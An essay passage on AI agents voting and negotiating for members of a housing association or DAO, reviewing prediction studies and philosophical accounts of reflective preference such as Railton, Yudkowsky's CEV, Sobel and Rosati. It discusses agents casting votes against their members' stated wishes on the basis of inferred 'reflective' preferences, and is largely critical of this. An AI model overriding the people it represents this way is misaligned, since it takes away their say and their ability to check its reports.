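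Participants from all four groups also said how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to the recipient organisations, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. They favoured the staff largely because they thought the staff knew the whole operation, which is close to weighting by competence. A DAO would do roughly the reverse, giving the most weight to the donors because they supplied the food.

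The groups in this study were mostly on the same side, and nobody stood to gain much money from a higher weight. Owners and renters arguing over an insulation bill might find it harder to be generous. The researchers and the charity had also settled the boundary problem before anybody chose a weight, by deciding which groups to invite. They did not include a separate group for the people who would eat the food.

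## What voters say they want, and how well an agent can learn it

Once the association has decided which households count and how much weight each gets, its agent still has to find out what they want. This was easy in the examples so far because every household had a complete ranking of the three plans. Real members often haven't thought about the question, or say one thing and do another.

### What people say, what they do, and what an agent predicts

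The owner who ranked the fee cut (F) first also paid to insulate her own bedroom last winter. Her stated preference is for F, but her revealed preference may be for warm rooms. Her choice shows only what she preferred among the options she had, at the prices she faced. She may have insulated the bedroom because she had given up on the association, or she may like insulation but not want to pay for her neighbours'.

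An agent's *prediction* of her vote is a guess about what she would say if asked, for example when her personal agent concludes from an interview and her heating bills that she would vote for R. People can easily forget this once agents vote, because a tally of predicted votes looks like a tally of actual votes.

People may exaggerate what they want or be unable to put it into words. Past choices are harder to fake, but an agent can only learn from them if there is a record. The renters have never voted in the association, and most DAO members rarely vote. An agent that relied on past votes would therefore know most about frequent voters, who need a representative least.

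### Instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well an AI agent can predict people's choices from their earlier choices and from their written instructions. They asked American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain payment against a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and afterwards made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and checked how many of the new choices each copy predicted. Part of people's pay could depend on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

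For the 267 people in the analysis, the agent given past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent given written instructions 71%. An agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time. So most of the accuracy came from information about how people in general choose, and the personal information added only six to nine percentage points. Two past choices from the harder questions predicted as well as the written instructions.

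The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found them hard to write. Claude also wrote instructions based on each person's first 13 choices, and an agent that followed these was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote.

A three-point gap in lottery choices doesn't show that a DAO should ignore what its members say. Many of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, which helps an agent that has seen the old choices. An agent can learn much less about a member's vote on hiring a lawyer from their vote on a trading fee. The test also treated people's further choices as the right answers, so if somebody chose rashly both times, an agent that copied the rashness scored better than one that followed their considered instructions.

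Two other results matter more for governance. First, people were bad at judging their own agents. Ellis and Huang asked each person which of the two agents should act for them. When one agent was better, 56% chose it, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. People may also trust an agent too much because they helped make it. The full title of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) includes the phrase "participation may drive overtrust". The researcher interviewed people to build agents that might make energy decisions for them, and planned to compare each agent's survey answers with the person's own. A check like this is worth having even when the member is happy with the agent.

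In the other result, the agent had both the instructions and the past choices. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An operator who gives an agent a member's interview and voting record without saying which takes priority leaves that decision to the company that trained the model.

### What a yes or no leaves out

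An agent that only casts votes can manage with a ranking, but one that negotiates also needs to know how strong the voter's preferences are. If it knew only the ballots of the two neighbours who both rank R, G, F, it would have to treat them alike. Yet the household with damp bedrooms prefers insulation to the repair fund by 9 points and its neighbour by only 1, while a new bicycle shed is worth 3 to each. Suppose other owners offer to vote for the shed in return for support for the repair fund over insulation, and the deal would decide both questions. The neighbour should accept, because it would lose 1 point and gain 3, but the damp household should refuse, because it would lose 9 and gain 3.

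So a negotiating agent has to know how strong its member's preferences are, which *trade-offs* the member would accept, and the member's *limits*, the things they won't give up for any offer. If a child in the damp household has asthma, the household's agent should not agree to vote for the fee cut in exchange for any number of bicycle sheds. An agent that recorded everything as points on one scale would eventually agree if the offer were large enough.

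It also matters whether the member has a view at all. If an owner has never thought about the repair fund, her agent can abstain, ask her, or guess. Even random guesses can overturn a real majority if there are enough of them. Guesses from a language model may be worse than random ones, which fall on both sides, because a thousand agents running on the same model may all guess the same way.

Anthis and colleagues tested how an agent's instructions affect how well it does for the person it represents. They ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents did better for their person when they stated the preferred budget in numbers. Telling them to exaggerate those numbers also helped, but less than having them state the numbers accurately. This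 is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to communicate strength of preference honestly.

Agents also had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less, so two owners who want the same thing could get different results because one asked for a pushier agent. Representing people also takes more than knowing their opinions. In a separate experiment with 746 real people, participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately, but one still wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

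### How questions shape the answers

An agent asking an owner about the fee cut could reasonably ask, "Would you like to pay less each month?" or "Would you give up a repair fund to pay less each month?" She might say yes to the first and no to the second, which would give her agent two accurately recorded stated preferences that conflict. The second question is better because it mentions what she would lose, though it still leaves out insulation.

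The form of the answer matters too. Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write a policy in ordinary language on how to govern "swarms", large groups of AI agents working together. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed as early as the rules allowed, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers switched to dividing a budget, because more money for one priority means less for another, and disagreements appeared. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but the same could easily happen in the association. All 100 owner households might approve a statement in favour of "a warm, well-kept and affordable building", and the agent would still not know which plan to choose.

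Interviews allow follow-up questions, which a fixed survey doesn't, but somebody still has to choose the questions. In 2026, thirty undergraduates in a class at Stanford's business school each trained a personal agent to vote on shareholder proposals. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), which their teacher wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes one student who began by telling her agent which issues she cared about, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that it kept asking about those same issues and was learning little new. An interviewer that follows up on whatever a member mentions first will learn a lot about only a small part of her views.

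Another student let the agent choose all the questions and then asked what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted companies to be transparent more than he wanted to restrict them. He thought this was exactly right, though he had never put it that way himself. The agent may have found a principle he already held, or offered him an attractive one that he then adopted. The essay raises the same doubt about its authors' own sessions, some of which felt like "letting Claude do the thinking for us".

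People's views can also change while a system is recording them. In the experiment with 746 people, Anthis and colleagues asked participants to divide a budget both before and after an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in a discussion. Participants' own answers changed by 13.9 percentage points on average. When participants joined the discussion themselves, the change was 15.4 points. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so some of this change is probably ordinary inconsistency in survey answers. But if even half of it is real, an agent relying on an interview from the start of a debate may be defending a view that its member has since dropped.

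### Representing a person without copying them

We need a standard to judge how well an agent represents someone. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that the obvious standard, that the agent should say what the person would have said, is both too strong and too weak.

It is too strong because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. If the association votes by show of hands, an agent that votes as its member would have voted does the job, even if the member would have made a sarcastic speech first. It is too weak because discussions have several rounds. An agent whose comment is only slightly wrong may lead a mediator to change the draft, everyone then responds to a different draft, and the errors build up. (An exact copy would avoid this problem, but real agents are only ever approximately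 right, and a small difference in wording can make a large difference to the result.)

Jarrett and colleagues propose judging the agent by the outcome instead. Their definition has four parts:

- p describes how the real participants behave, meaning how likely each of them is to say any given thing in any given situation.
- a describes how the group behaves once agents have replaced some or all of them.
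- m is a *mechanism*, a procedure that turns what everyone says into an outcome. It could be a vote or an AI mediator.
- Q gives the benefit that each participant gets from an outcome.

The agents' error is then

D(p, a) = max over m and Q of L(E[Q | p, m], E[Q | a, m])

where E[Q | p, m] is the benefit each person can expect when the real participants use mechanism m, E[Q | a, m] is the same with the agents taking part, and L measures how far apart the two are. Taking the maximum means that the agents are judged on the mechanism and the benefits for which they do worst. If D is zero, the agents are perfect representatives, whatever words they use.

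The paper proves that an exact copy always passes this test, and that other agents can also pass when part of what people say never affects anyone's benefits.

The definition depends heavily on which mechanisms it covers. The owners prefer the repair fund to insulation by 65 to 35. If one household's agent votes the wrong way, the repair fund still wins, so by this standard the agent has represented the household perfectly in that vote. Taking the maximum over many mechanisms helps, because the mistake would change the result under a mechanism where that household's vote was decisive. But anyone who tests agents with only one mechanism could approve agents that ignore their members.

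Jarrett and colleagues' own experiment shows some of this. They used records of 1,662 discussions in which 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five, considered questions such as whether to tax large fortunes. In each discussion, participants wrote their opinions, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, participants wrote critiques of it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two language models, one small and one about thirty times larger, to write a participant's critique, and tested them on people and questions left out of the training data.

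For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Before training, the larger model generated text questioning why there should be a tax at all. After training, its output supported the draft but included a warning against a tax so severe that people would leave. Even after training, the smaller model's output contained only agreement and a statement that the draft captured the nuances well.

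The researchers then replaced the real critiques with the agents' and let the mediator revise the statement again. With untrained agents, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement changed significantly, but with trained agents it changed little or not at all, even when agents replaced everyone in the group.

A second measure used a large language model to judge whether the new statement was as good as the one based on the real critiques. When an agent replaced only one participant, the choice of agent made little difference. Even the small untrained model scored only 13 percentage points below the best possible result, compared with 30 when agents replaced the whole group. The researchers think this is probably because the mediator disregards critiques that are far from the others. That makes a bad agent look acceptable, but also means a real participant with an unusual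 view may have little effect.

In the experiment, demographic facts such as age, income and party helped an agent much less than the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Once an agent had those opinions and critiques, adding the demographic facts made almost no difference.

These results are promising but cover only a small part of representing someone. The agents wrote only the critiques, and they could read the person's opinion on the question first. The agreement scores came from another AI model rather than from the participants. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative. They intend their agents to simulate decision procedures before real people use them, not to replace people who are accountable for decisions.

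### How often agents predict a vote correctly

Most other studies use a simpler test: how often the agent's answer matches the person's. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports a well-known early result. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies. The site drew on 67 policies from the candidates' programmes and collected 8,719 choices. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted about 77% of choices correctly and several others about 70%, though all six models are now old and weak.

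The models in this test were given only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and none of the choices made by the people whose answers they predicted. The 77% therefore measures how well a model can guess from the type of person somebody is, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that a digital twin can learn what its owner thinks. An agent that had interviewed the person might do better.

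Even so, the models usually beat a rule that assumes people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. For left-wing participants choosing policies from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time.

Suppose every owner in the association has an agent that is right 77% of the time, and the agents' mistakes are independent. The owners prefer the repair fund to the fee cut by 55 to 45. On average, the agents would vote for the repair fund by only about 53 to 47, because random mistakes bring any majority closer to an even split. In any single vote, the fee cut would have roughly a 22% chance of winning.

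Mistakes can do more damage when they fall more heavily on one group. All six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and those of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without. These gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group. Suppose the association's agents were right for 80% of the 35 households that prefer insulation to the repair fund, but for only 60% of the 65 that prefer the repair fund. On average, insulation would get 28 correct votes and 26 mistaken ones, and would win by 54 to 46. A community therefore can't judge from a single accuracy figure whether its agents are fair.

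Models that are mediocre at predicting individuals can still help estimate what a whole group wants. Gudiño and colleagues used the choices of 5% of their 267 volunteers to explain about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. The benefit was smaller with larger samples. Such models are therefore more attractive as a supplement to a survey than as a replacement for anyone's vote.

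Without training, the models always picked whichever of the two policies came first. Trained models did better, but in some cases they gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order. An operator can detect this bias by asking every question in both orders.

Gudiño-Rosero, the lead researcher, reprinted the Brazilian study in a 2026 doctoral thesis without a new test of its accuracy. The thesis adds a study of Swiss politics in which agents for 138 members of parliament draw on the members' votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. One check had each agent rate how well a party press release represented its politician, then compared that rating with one based on the politician's speeches on the same issue. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.25 for the Centre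 party and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A language model produced both ratings, so the correlation measures consistency more than accuracy.

Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative politicians may hold more varied views or state what they want less directly, but doesn't rule out bias in the models' training text. Better records did not fix the problem. The thesis concludes that we should ask whom a digital twin is accurate for, as well as how accurate it is overall. It also warns that people who trust their twins may stop learning about what they are voting on, and that a government could use the twins' detailed political profiles to monitor citizens.

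Unlike the Brazilian models, the Stanford students' agents had talked to the people they represented. Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their answers would be used to test the agents. They then trained their agents, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the agents matched 62% of the students' votes, only a little better than tossing a coin.

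Two agents matched all ten. One belonged to the student who had noticed the repetitive questions. She told it to ask ten rapid questions that it expected her to find very hard, and it moved on to subjects such as gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions, then told his agent to interview him about his values and challenge his replies. As they argued, it periodically summarised what it thought he believed so that he could correct it.

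Both methods make sense because they focus on what the agent doesn't yet know, but the perfect scores are weak evidence that they work. The essay puts the odds of getting two such scores by coin tossing at about 1 in 4,600, but coin tossing is the wrong comparison for agents that are right 62% of the time. A group of thirty such agents would produce at least two perfect scores about 1 time in 40, and more often if some students were easier to predict than others. With a few dozen students trying different methods, at least one method was likely to look good by chance.

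The 62% may also understate how well the agents did, because an agent can't reliably match someone whose answers are inconsistent. The students voted only once, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers a week later.

### When the agents bargained

In the following week's class, the students' agents entered a mock legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens to offer other agents for their votes, and could also make public statements. The software enforced any deal an agent accepted, and the students could watch but not intervene.

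One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, as the student would have wanted a shrewd politician to do. The paper acknowledges that this could have been a fluke.

Other agents did badly. One voted against its student's preference on every proposal and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student, who suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents bribed allies whose votes they already had, when they should have been trying to win over opponents.

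The paper concludes that almost none of the agents knew what their students would fight for, trade away, or refuse to compromise on. That fits what happened, but other explanations are possible. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully. The bribes to allies also look more like a failure to understand majority voting than a lack of information about the students. A better interview would help an agent that knows too little about its student, but not one that misunderstands voting. An operator can find that second problem only by testing agents in negotiations before they bargain over anything real.

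### Agents judged against past results

Interviewing every member takes time, and a DAO already has a public record of every vote. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) used such records to test an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs. For each proposal, the agent read the text, the forum discussion, the votes so far and what had happened after similar proposals. Its instructions were to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth, and it did not try to follow any member's preferences.

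The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. The agent did almost as well (91.7%) when it decided before voting began, so seeing the votes so far was not the main reason for its high match rate. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using such an agent as a representative.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, however. On average, the winning option had 94% of the voting power behind it. A representative matters most when a vote is contested, and on the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60%, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

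The comparison with human voters is also misleading, because agreement with results measures how well an agent predicts the winner, not how well it represents the people who voted. A member who votes against the winning side has not made a mistake, since she may want something else. If she loses every vote, a personal agent that represents her perfectly will never match the final result.

Treating past results as the right answers also favors the largest holders, because DAOs weight votes by tokens held. Capponi and colleagues found that, on the contested proposals, the agent agreed with 67% of the voters on average but only 45% of the voting power. An agent that sides with most voters can therefore score worse against the final results than one that sides with the largest holders.

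The same thing would happen in the association if it had always voted by floor area. The fee cut would beat the repair fund by 60% to 40%, so an agent that recommended the fee cut would be marked correct, even though 55 of the 100 owner households prefer the repair fund. Developers who adjusted the agent to improve its score would be teaching it to favour the owners of large flats, possibly without having decided that floor area should count. The renters would not affect the score, because they have never had a vote for the agent to match.

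## What voters would endorse on reflection: the argument and the objections

An agent can learn exactly what its member wants even when that want rests on a mistake. Suppose many of the 45 owner households that put the fee cut (F) first wrongly think insulation never pays for itself. Their ballots accurately record what they want today. Their agents could cast those ballots, or the ones the households would fill in if they knew better. Philosophers have tried for decades to define "if they knew better", and whether an agent should act on it depends a lot on the definition.

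### What a reflective preference is

Reflection always takes some particular form, so an exact definition has to specify the process. Let S be a person as she is now, r a process of learning and thinking, and r(S) the person she would be after it. S has a reflective preference for x over y, relative to r, if r(S) would want S to choose x over y.

The last clause is roundabout because the vote a fully informed owner would cast may be wrong for her actual self. An owner who knew everything about the building would vote against paying for a survey of its walls, because she would already know what it would find. Her actual self, who knows very little about them, should probably vote for the survey. So the useful question is what the well-informed owner would want her uninformed self to do.

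The process r can include several things:

- She gets the relevant facts right. For example, she learns that insulation would cost her £3,000 and save her £300 a year in heating.
- She makes her preferences consistent. If she prefers the fee cut to the repair fund, the repair fund to insulation, and insulation to the fee cut, at least one of these has to go.
- She takes time to think, perhaps a week instead of the two minutes before the meeting.
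- She hears from other people, including those who disagree with her and those the decision would affect.
- She approves of the desires she ends up with. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug and also wants that craving not to move him. An owner might similarly notice that she always votes for whatever is cheapest this month, and wish she didn't.

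Doing one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, someone who thinks for a month about false figures may only become more confident in her mistaken view.

A reflective preference is also different from what is good for the person. An owner who is about to sell might, after much thought, vote for insulation for the renters' sake, knowing that she will lose money. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that philosophers who define a person's good by her informed desires have usually left out some of those desires, partly to make room for this kind of self-sacrifice. A reflective preference is not the same as what the agent thinks is right, either. If the agent favours insulation because of climate change, but no amount of reflection would make the owner care about that, her reflective preference may still be for the fee cut.

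### Reflective equilibrium and ideal advisers

John Rawls described one process of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases and, where they clash, revises one or the other until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Suppose an owner believes that households should pay only for what they use, but also that everybody should help mend the roof, which leaks only into the top floor. She could drop the principle and lose her main objection to sharing the cost of insulation, or drop her judgment about the roof, in which case she may end up opposing the repair fund too. Rawls used the method to argue about justice, not to predict votes, and it doesn't settle which of the two she will drop.

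Other philosophers imagine a person being advised by an improved version of themselves. Peter Railton set out an influential theory of this kind in the 1986 article *Moral Realism*. He compares a person, A, with A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in working out how to achieve an end. On this theory, A's good is what A+ would want A to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids instead.

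Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. This helps anyone designing an agent, because nobody can simulate an all-knowing owner, but an agent can check facts about an owner's situation, such as the size of a heating bill.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith used a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do, and argued that the desires of fully rational people would converge. If that is true, the owners disagree only because some of them are ignorant or confused, and a good enough agent could find the answer without counting votes. Sobel replies in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith gives no adequate reason to expect this. On a related point, Smith says in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that the book was wrong about what makes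 it possible to criticise people's desires for things they want for their own sake, though he thinks a better answer is available. Building an agent that relied on convergence would be rash.

Better information may not change the preference of an owner who wants the renters' bedrooms to stay cold because she dislikes renters. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, addresses preferences like hers, which are perverse rather than mistaken. A common response is to protect the victims with rights. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon, because a ranking shows little of what lies behind it. He thinks we should first see whether we can "launder" the dirty preferences. But an agent that laundered this owner's vote would be doing something very different from telling her about heating bills.

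### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the builders of a superintelligent AI should have it work out what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had spent longer maturing in one another's company and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

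The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but defeats his purpose. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the deeper sense his *volition*, and describes how far an estimate of it can be from his decision. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree with the estimate once somebody explained it, medium if he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. An estimate can also have *spread*, when nobody can predict where Fred's thinking would lead, and *muddle*, when his wishes contradict each other.

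People's extrapolated wishes may conflict, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle these conflicts by simple majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

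Later in the essay, Yudkowsky makes the rules for balancing wishes optional, because a system that begins by requiring compromise might make it too hard for people to agree on something better. That leaves the essay without a settled procedure for conflicts. He also accepts that if 80% of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to prevent this by building in a list of rights, since that would impose the programmers' values on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it.

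The association would face the same danger on a smaller scale. If its agent extrapolated only the owners' wishes, the renters would have to hope the owners became kinder on reflection.

Yudkowsky has a much more modest rule for people who help one another. They shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A governance agent should probably follow this rule too. The Stanford students' agents matched only 62% of their votes, and predicting what people would think after reflection is usually harder than predicting what they think now.

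### The argument for following reflective preferences

The case for letting an agent look past a member's stated vote runs roughly as follows:

1. People's votes often rest on mistaken beliefs about what the options would do.
2. People care more about their ends than about the means they have mistakenly chosen.
3. An agent can sometimes tell what a voter's ends are and that her vote won't serve them.
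4. So in those cases the agent serves her better by correcting the mistake than by carrying it out.

Suppose 20 of the association's 45 fee-cutting households wrongly believe that insulation (R) doesn't pay for itself, and would put it first if they learned that it does. Insulation would then have 55 of the 100 first choices, the fee cut 25 and the repair fund (G) 20. Insulation now loses to the repair fund by 65 to 35, but it would then win by 55 to 45.

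It is hard to deny that voters make mistakes, especially members who use an agent because they have no time to read proposals. But a vote can look mistaken when it isn't. An owner who saves £300 a year recovers the £3,000 after ten years and is £1,500 ahead after fifteen. If she moves out after four, she has saved £1,200 and is £1,800 worse off, unless the buyer pays more for a warm flat. An owner who expects to move soon could know all the figures and still sensibly vote for the fee cut, which is one reason the other 25 households might not switch.

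The claim about ends and means fits Fred and Lonnie well. Fred, for example, doesn't want box A for its own sake. Sobel's 2009 article describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. The marriage she wants is an imagined one that differs from the one she would have. Sobel thinks informed desires deserve more authority because they respond to what an option would really be like.

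David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether this explanation is sufficient, comparing the improved self to a repaired watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, Enoch argues, if a person's wants are what make things good for her, it isn't clear why we should replace them with the wants of an imaginary, better-informed version of her. Sobel replies that to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you might clean her palate between samples and change their order. You would do this even though no flavour is correct apart from her liking it, because you want her to respond to the ice cream and not to whatever she tasted before it.

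That seems a good answer, but it supports only limited correction. It justifies telling the owner what insulation costs and what a warm flat feels like, but not making her more generous or more patient with scaffolding.

Sometimes a voter values the means as well as the end. An owner may want to keep £3,000 under her own control even if she would get it back, or she may hate owing things to her neighbours. She may also want the association to count her judgment, good or bad. An agent that treats her vote as a clumsy attempt to save money misunderstands what she wants.

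The agent also has to know both what an option would do and what each owner cares about, and being good at one doesn't make it good at the other. A surveyor can check whether insulation pays back in ten years, but the owner knows much better than the surveyor whether she cares about money in ten years' time. A few errors about what owners care about could change the result. If the agent has wrongly moved 5 of the 20 households, the true count between insulation and the repair fund is a 50–50 tie, and if it has wrongly moved 6, the repair fund should win. If each of the 20 predictions independently had a 77% chance of being right, which is how often the best model in the Brazilian study predicted people's choices, insulation would truly have a majority only about half the time.

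The argument has a gap even if all its premises are true, because "correcting the mistake" could mean changing the vote or informing the voter. Fred's friend can give him box B, or can open both boxes and let him look. If the agent can easily tell the owner about the savings and she has time to read a message, the argument gives it no reason to change her vote for her. The argument is stronger when a decision can't wait or the member never answers.

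### New facts and new values

Suppose instead that insulation never pays for itself and all 45 households that want the fee cut know it. Suppose also that if 20 of them spent six months having dinner with the renters, they would come to care about the renters' cold bedrooms and would put insulation first. The count would again be 55 for insulation, 25 for the fee cut and 20 for the repair fund.

An agent that votes for insulation on this basis has a much weaker case. When the owners learned about the savings, they found a better way to get something they already wanted. Here they would have acquired a new aim, and today's owners could fairly object that the agent had represented different, kinder people instead of them.

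Yudkowsky would sometimes disregard a person's present desire because the person would reject it after changing. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says it is because Steve hurts others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he wants to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, though he admits that this is a medium-distance estimate. The estimate is convincing largely because Fred already holds the belief that condemns his desire. An agent has nothing comparable to rely on if its owner would become generous after six months of dinners but has no wish to become generous now.

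*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) offers a way to tell some improvements in values from mere changes. It suggests that a new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might come to see both as parts of respect. An owner who believes that those who pay should benefit might extend that value to renters after noticing that they pay too, through their rent. If she changed her mind because the committee chairman had been flattering her for months, her values would have changed without improving in this way.

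They also warn that even purely factual correction involves value judgments. Someone has to decide what counts as "full information", and a list of preferences doesn't settle that. In the association, an agent could tell the fee-cutters about a renter's child with asthma, or about a pensioner on the second floor who can hardly afford the current fee. Both facts are relevant, but they support opposite decisions, so an agent that mentions only one of them in a short message is already taking a side.

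Visiting a damp bedroom is even harder to classify. The owner learns what damp smells like and what it does to a mattress, but she may also start to feel sorry for the family. Railton's A+ has vivid as well as complete knowledge, so the visit would count as information for him. An agent could reasonably offer her the visit, but it shouldn't cast her vote as though she had gone.

### Different routes to different answers

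Two people who start with the same views and learn the same facts may still end up disagreeing if they learn the facts in a different order. An owner who first reads about the heating savings may get interested, talk to the renters and come to see insulation as the decent thing to do. If she first reads about a nearby block whose contractor went bankrupt halfway through the work, she may come to distrust all large projects and dismiss the savings figures as sales talk.

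Railton recognizes the problem and suggests in a footnote that we can often predict how a small change in someone's beliefs would change her desires, and that enough small changes might take us to A+. He adds that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

A person's outlook also changes over her life, so the improved version of her at thirty may give different advice from the improved version at seventy. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel raises this and several other objections to the kind of theory Railton holds. (Sobel's later reply to Enoch is compatible with that article, since it defends the general idea of idealising desires.) One suggestion is to imagine a parliament in which a person's possible future selves vote and bargain. That would produce an answer, but somebody would have to choose the members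 and the voting rule, and the agent would have to make a collective decision within every household before making one for the association.

More simply, an agent could present the arguments for and against insulation in several orders and treat the owner as having a reflective preference only if she would reach the same answer each time. Otherwise it would report that reflection doesn't settle the matter for her and use the vote she gave. Many owners might have no reflective preference between two similar plans, and that seems a reasonable thing to say about them. Railton allows for something like this, since A+ may find several sets of wants equally good for A.

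### The adviser as a stranger

A fully informed self may be so different from the actual person that its wishes carry no authority for her. Connie Rosati argued this in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviews. A blunt person's ideal adviser, for example, would need empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to somebody who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

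Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of complete insensitivity would have to be so changeable that she had no stable personality from which to prefer either. Sobel raises a similar difficulty about experiencing very different lives, and adds that an adviser used to a perfect life might conclude that the actual person, with her limited life, would be better off dead.

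Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The convert thinks the actual person ought to convert too, but from the actual person's point of view this would be unreasonable, even after hearing what the convert wants. Shemmer therefore proposes that an informed self shouldn't give advice that couldn't, even in principle, be justified to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust, because such advice "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition".

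These objections seriously damage theories that define a person's whole good by the wishes of an all-knowing adviser, but they do much less damage to the case for a governance agent that tells someone about her heating bill. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options, rather than everything the person is capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* treats theories based on informed preferences separately from those based on ideal preferences, and argues that the former are more plausible than their critics allow. An owner can learn about the payback period, the risk of delay and the effect on the renters in an evening and still be recognisably the same person.

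The objections are stronger for bigger questions. If a DAO is deciding whether to remain a hobby project or become a company, members may need to imagine quite different lives, and an agent's guess about what their informed selves would want deserves less weight. A member may also have ideals that she doesn't yet live up to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that such ideals are already part of a person's motivations, so a theory of informed desire can count them. An agent could count them too, provided the member has told it what they are.

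### Claims that nobody can check

If an agent reports that an owner wants the fee cut, anybody can check by asking her. But asking her can't verify a report that she would want insulation after reflecting, because she hasn't reflected yet. If she protests, the operator can reply that she needs more time. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what people actually say and bully them in the name of their own freedom.

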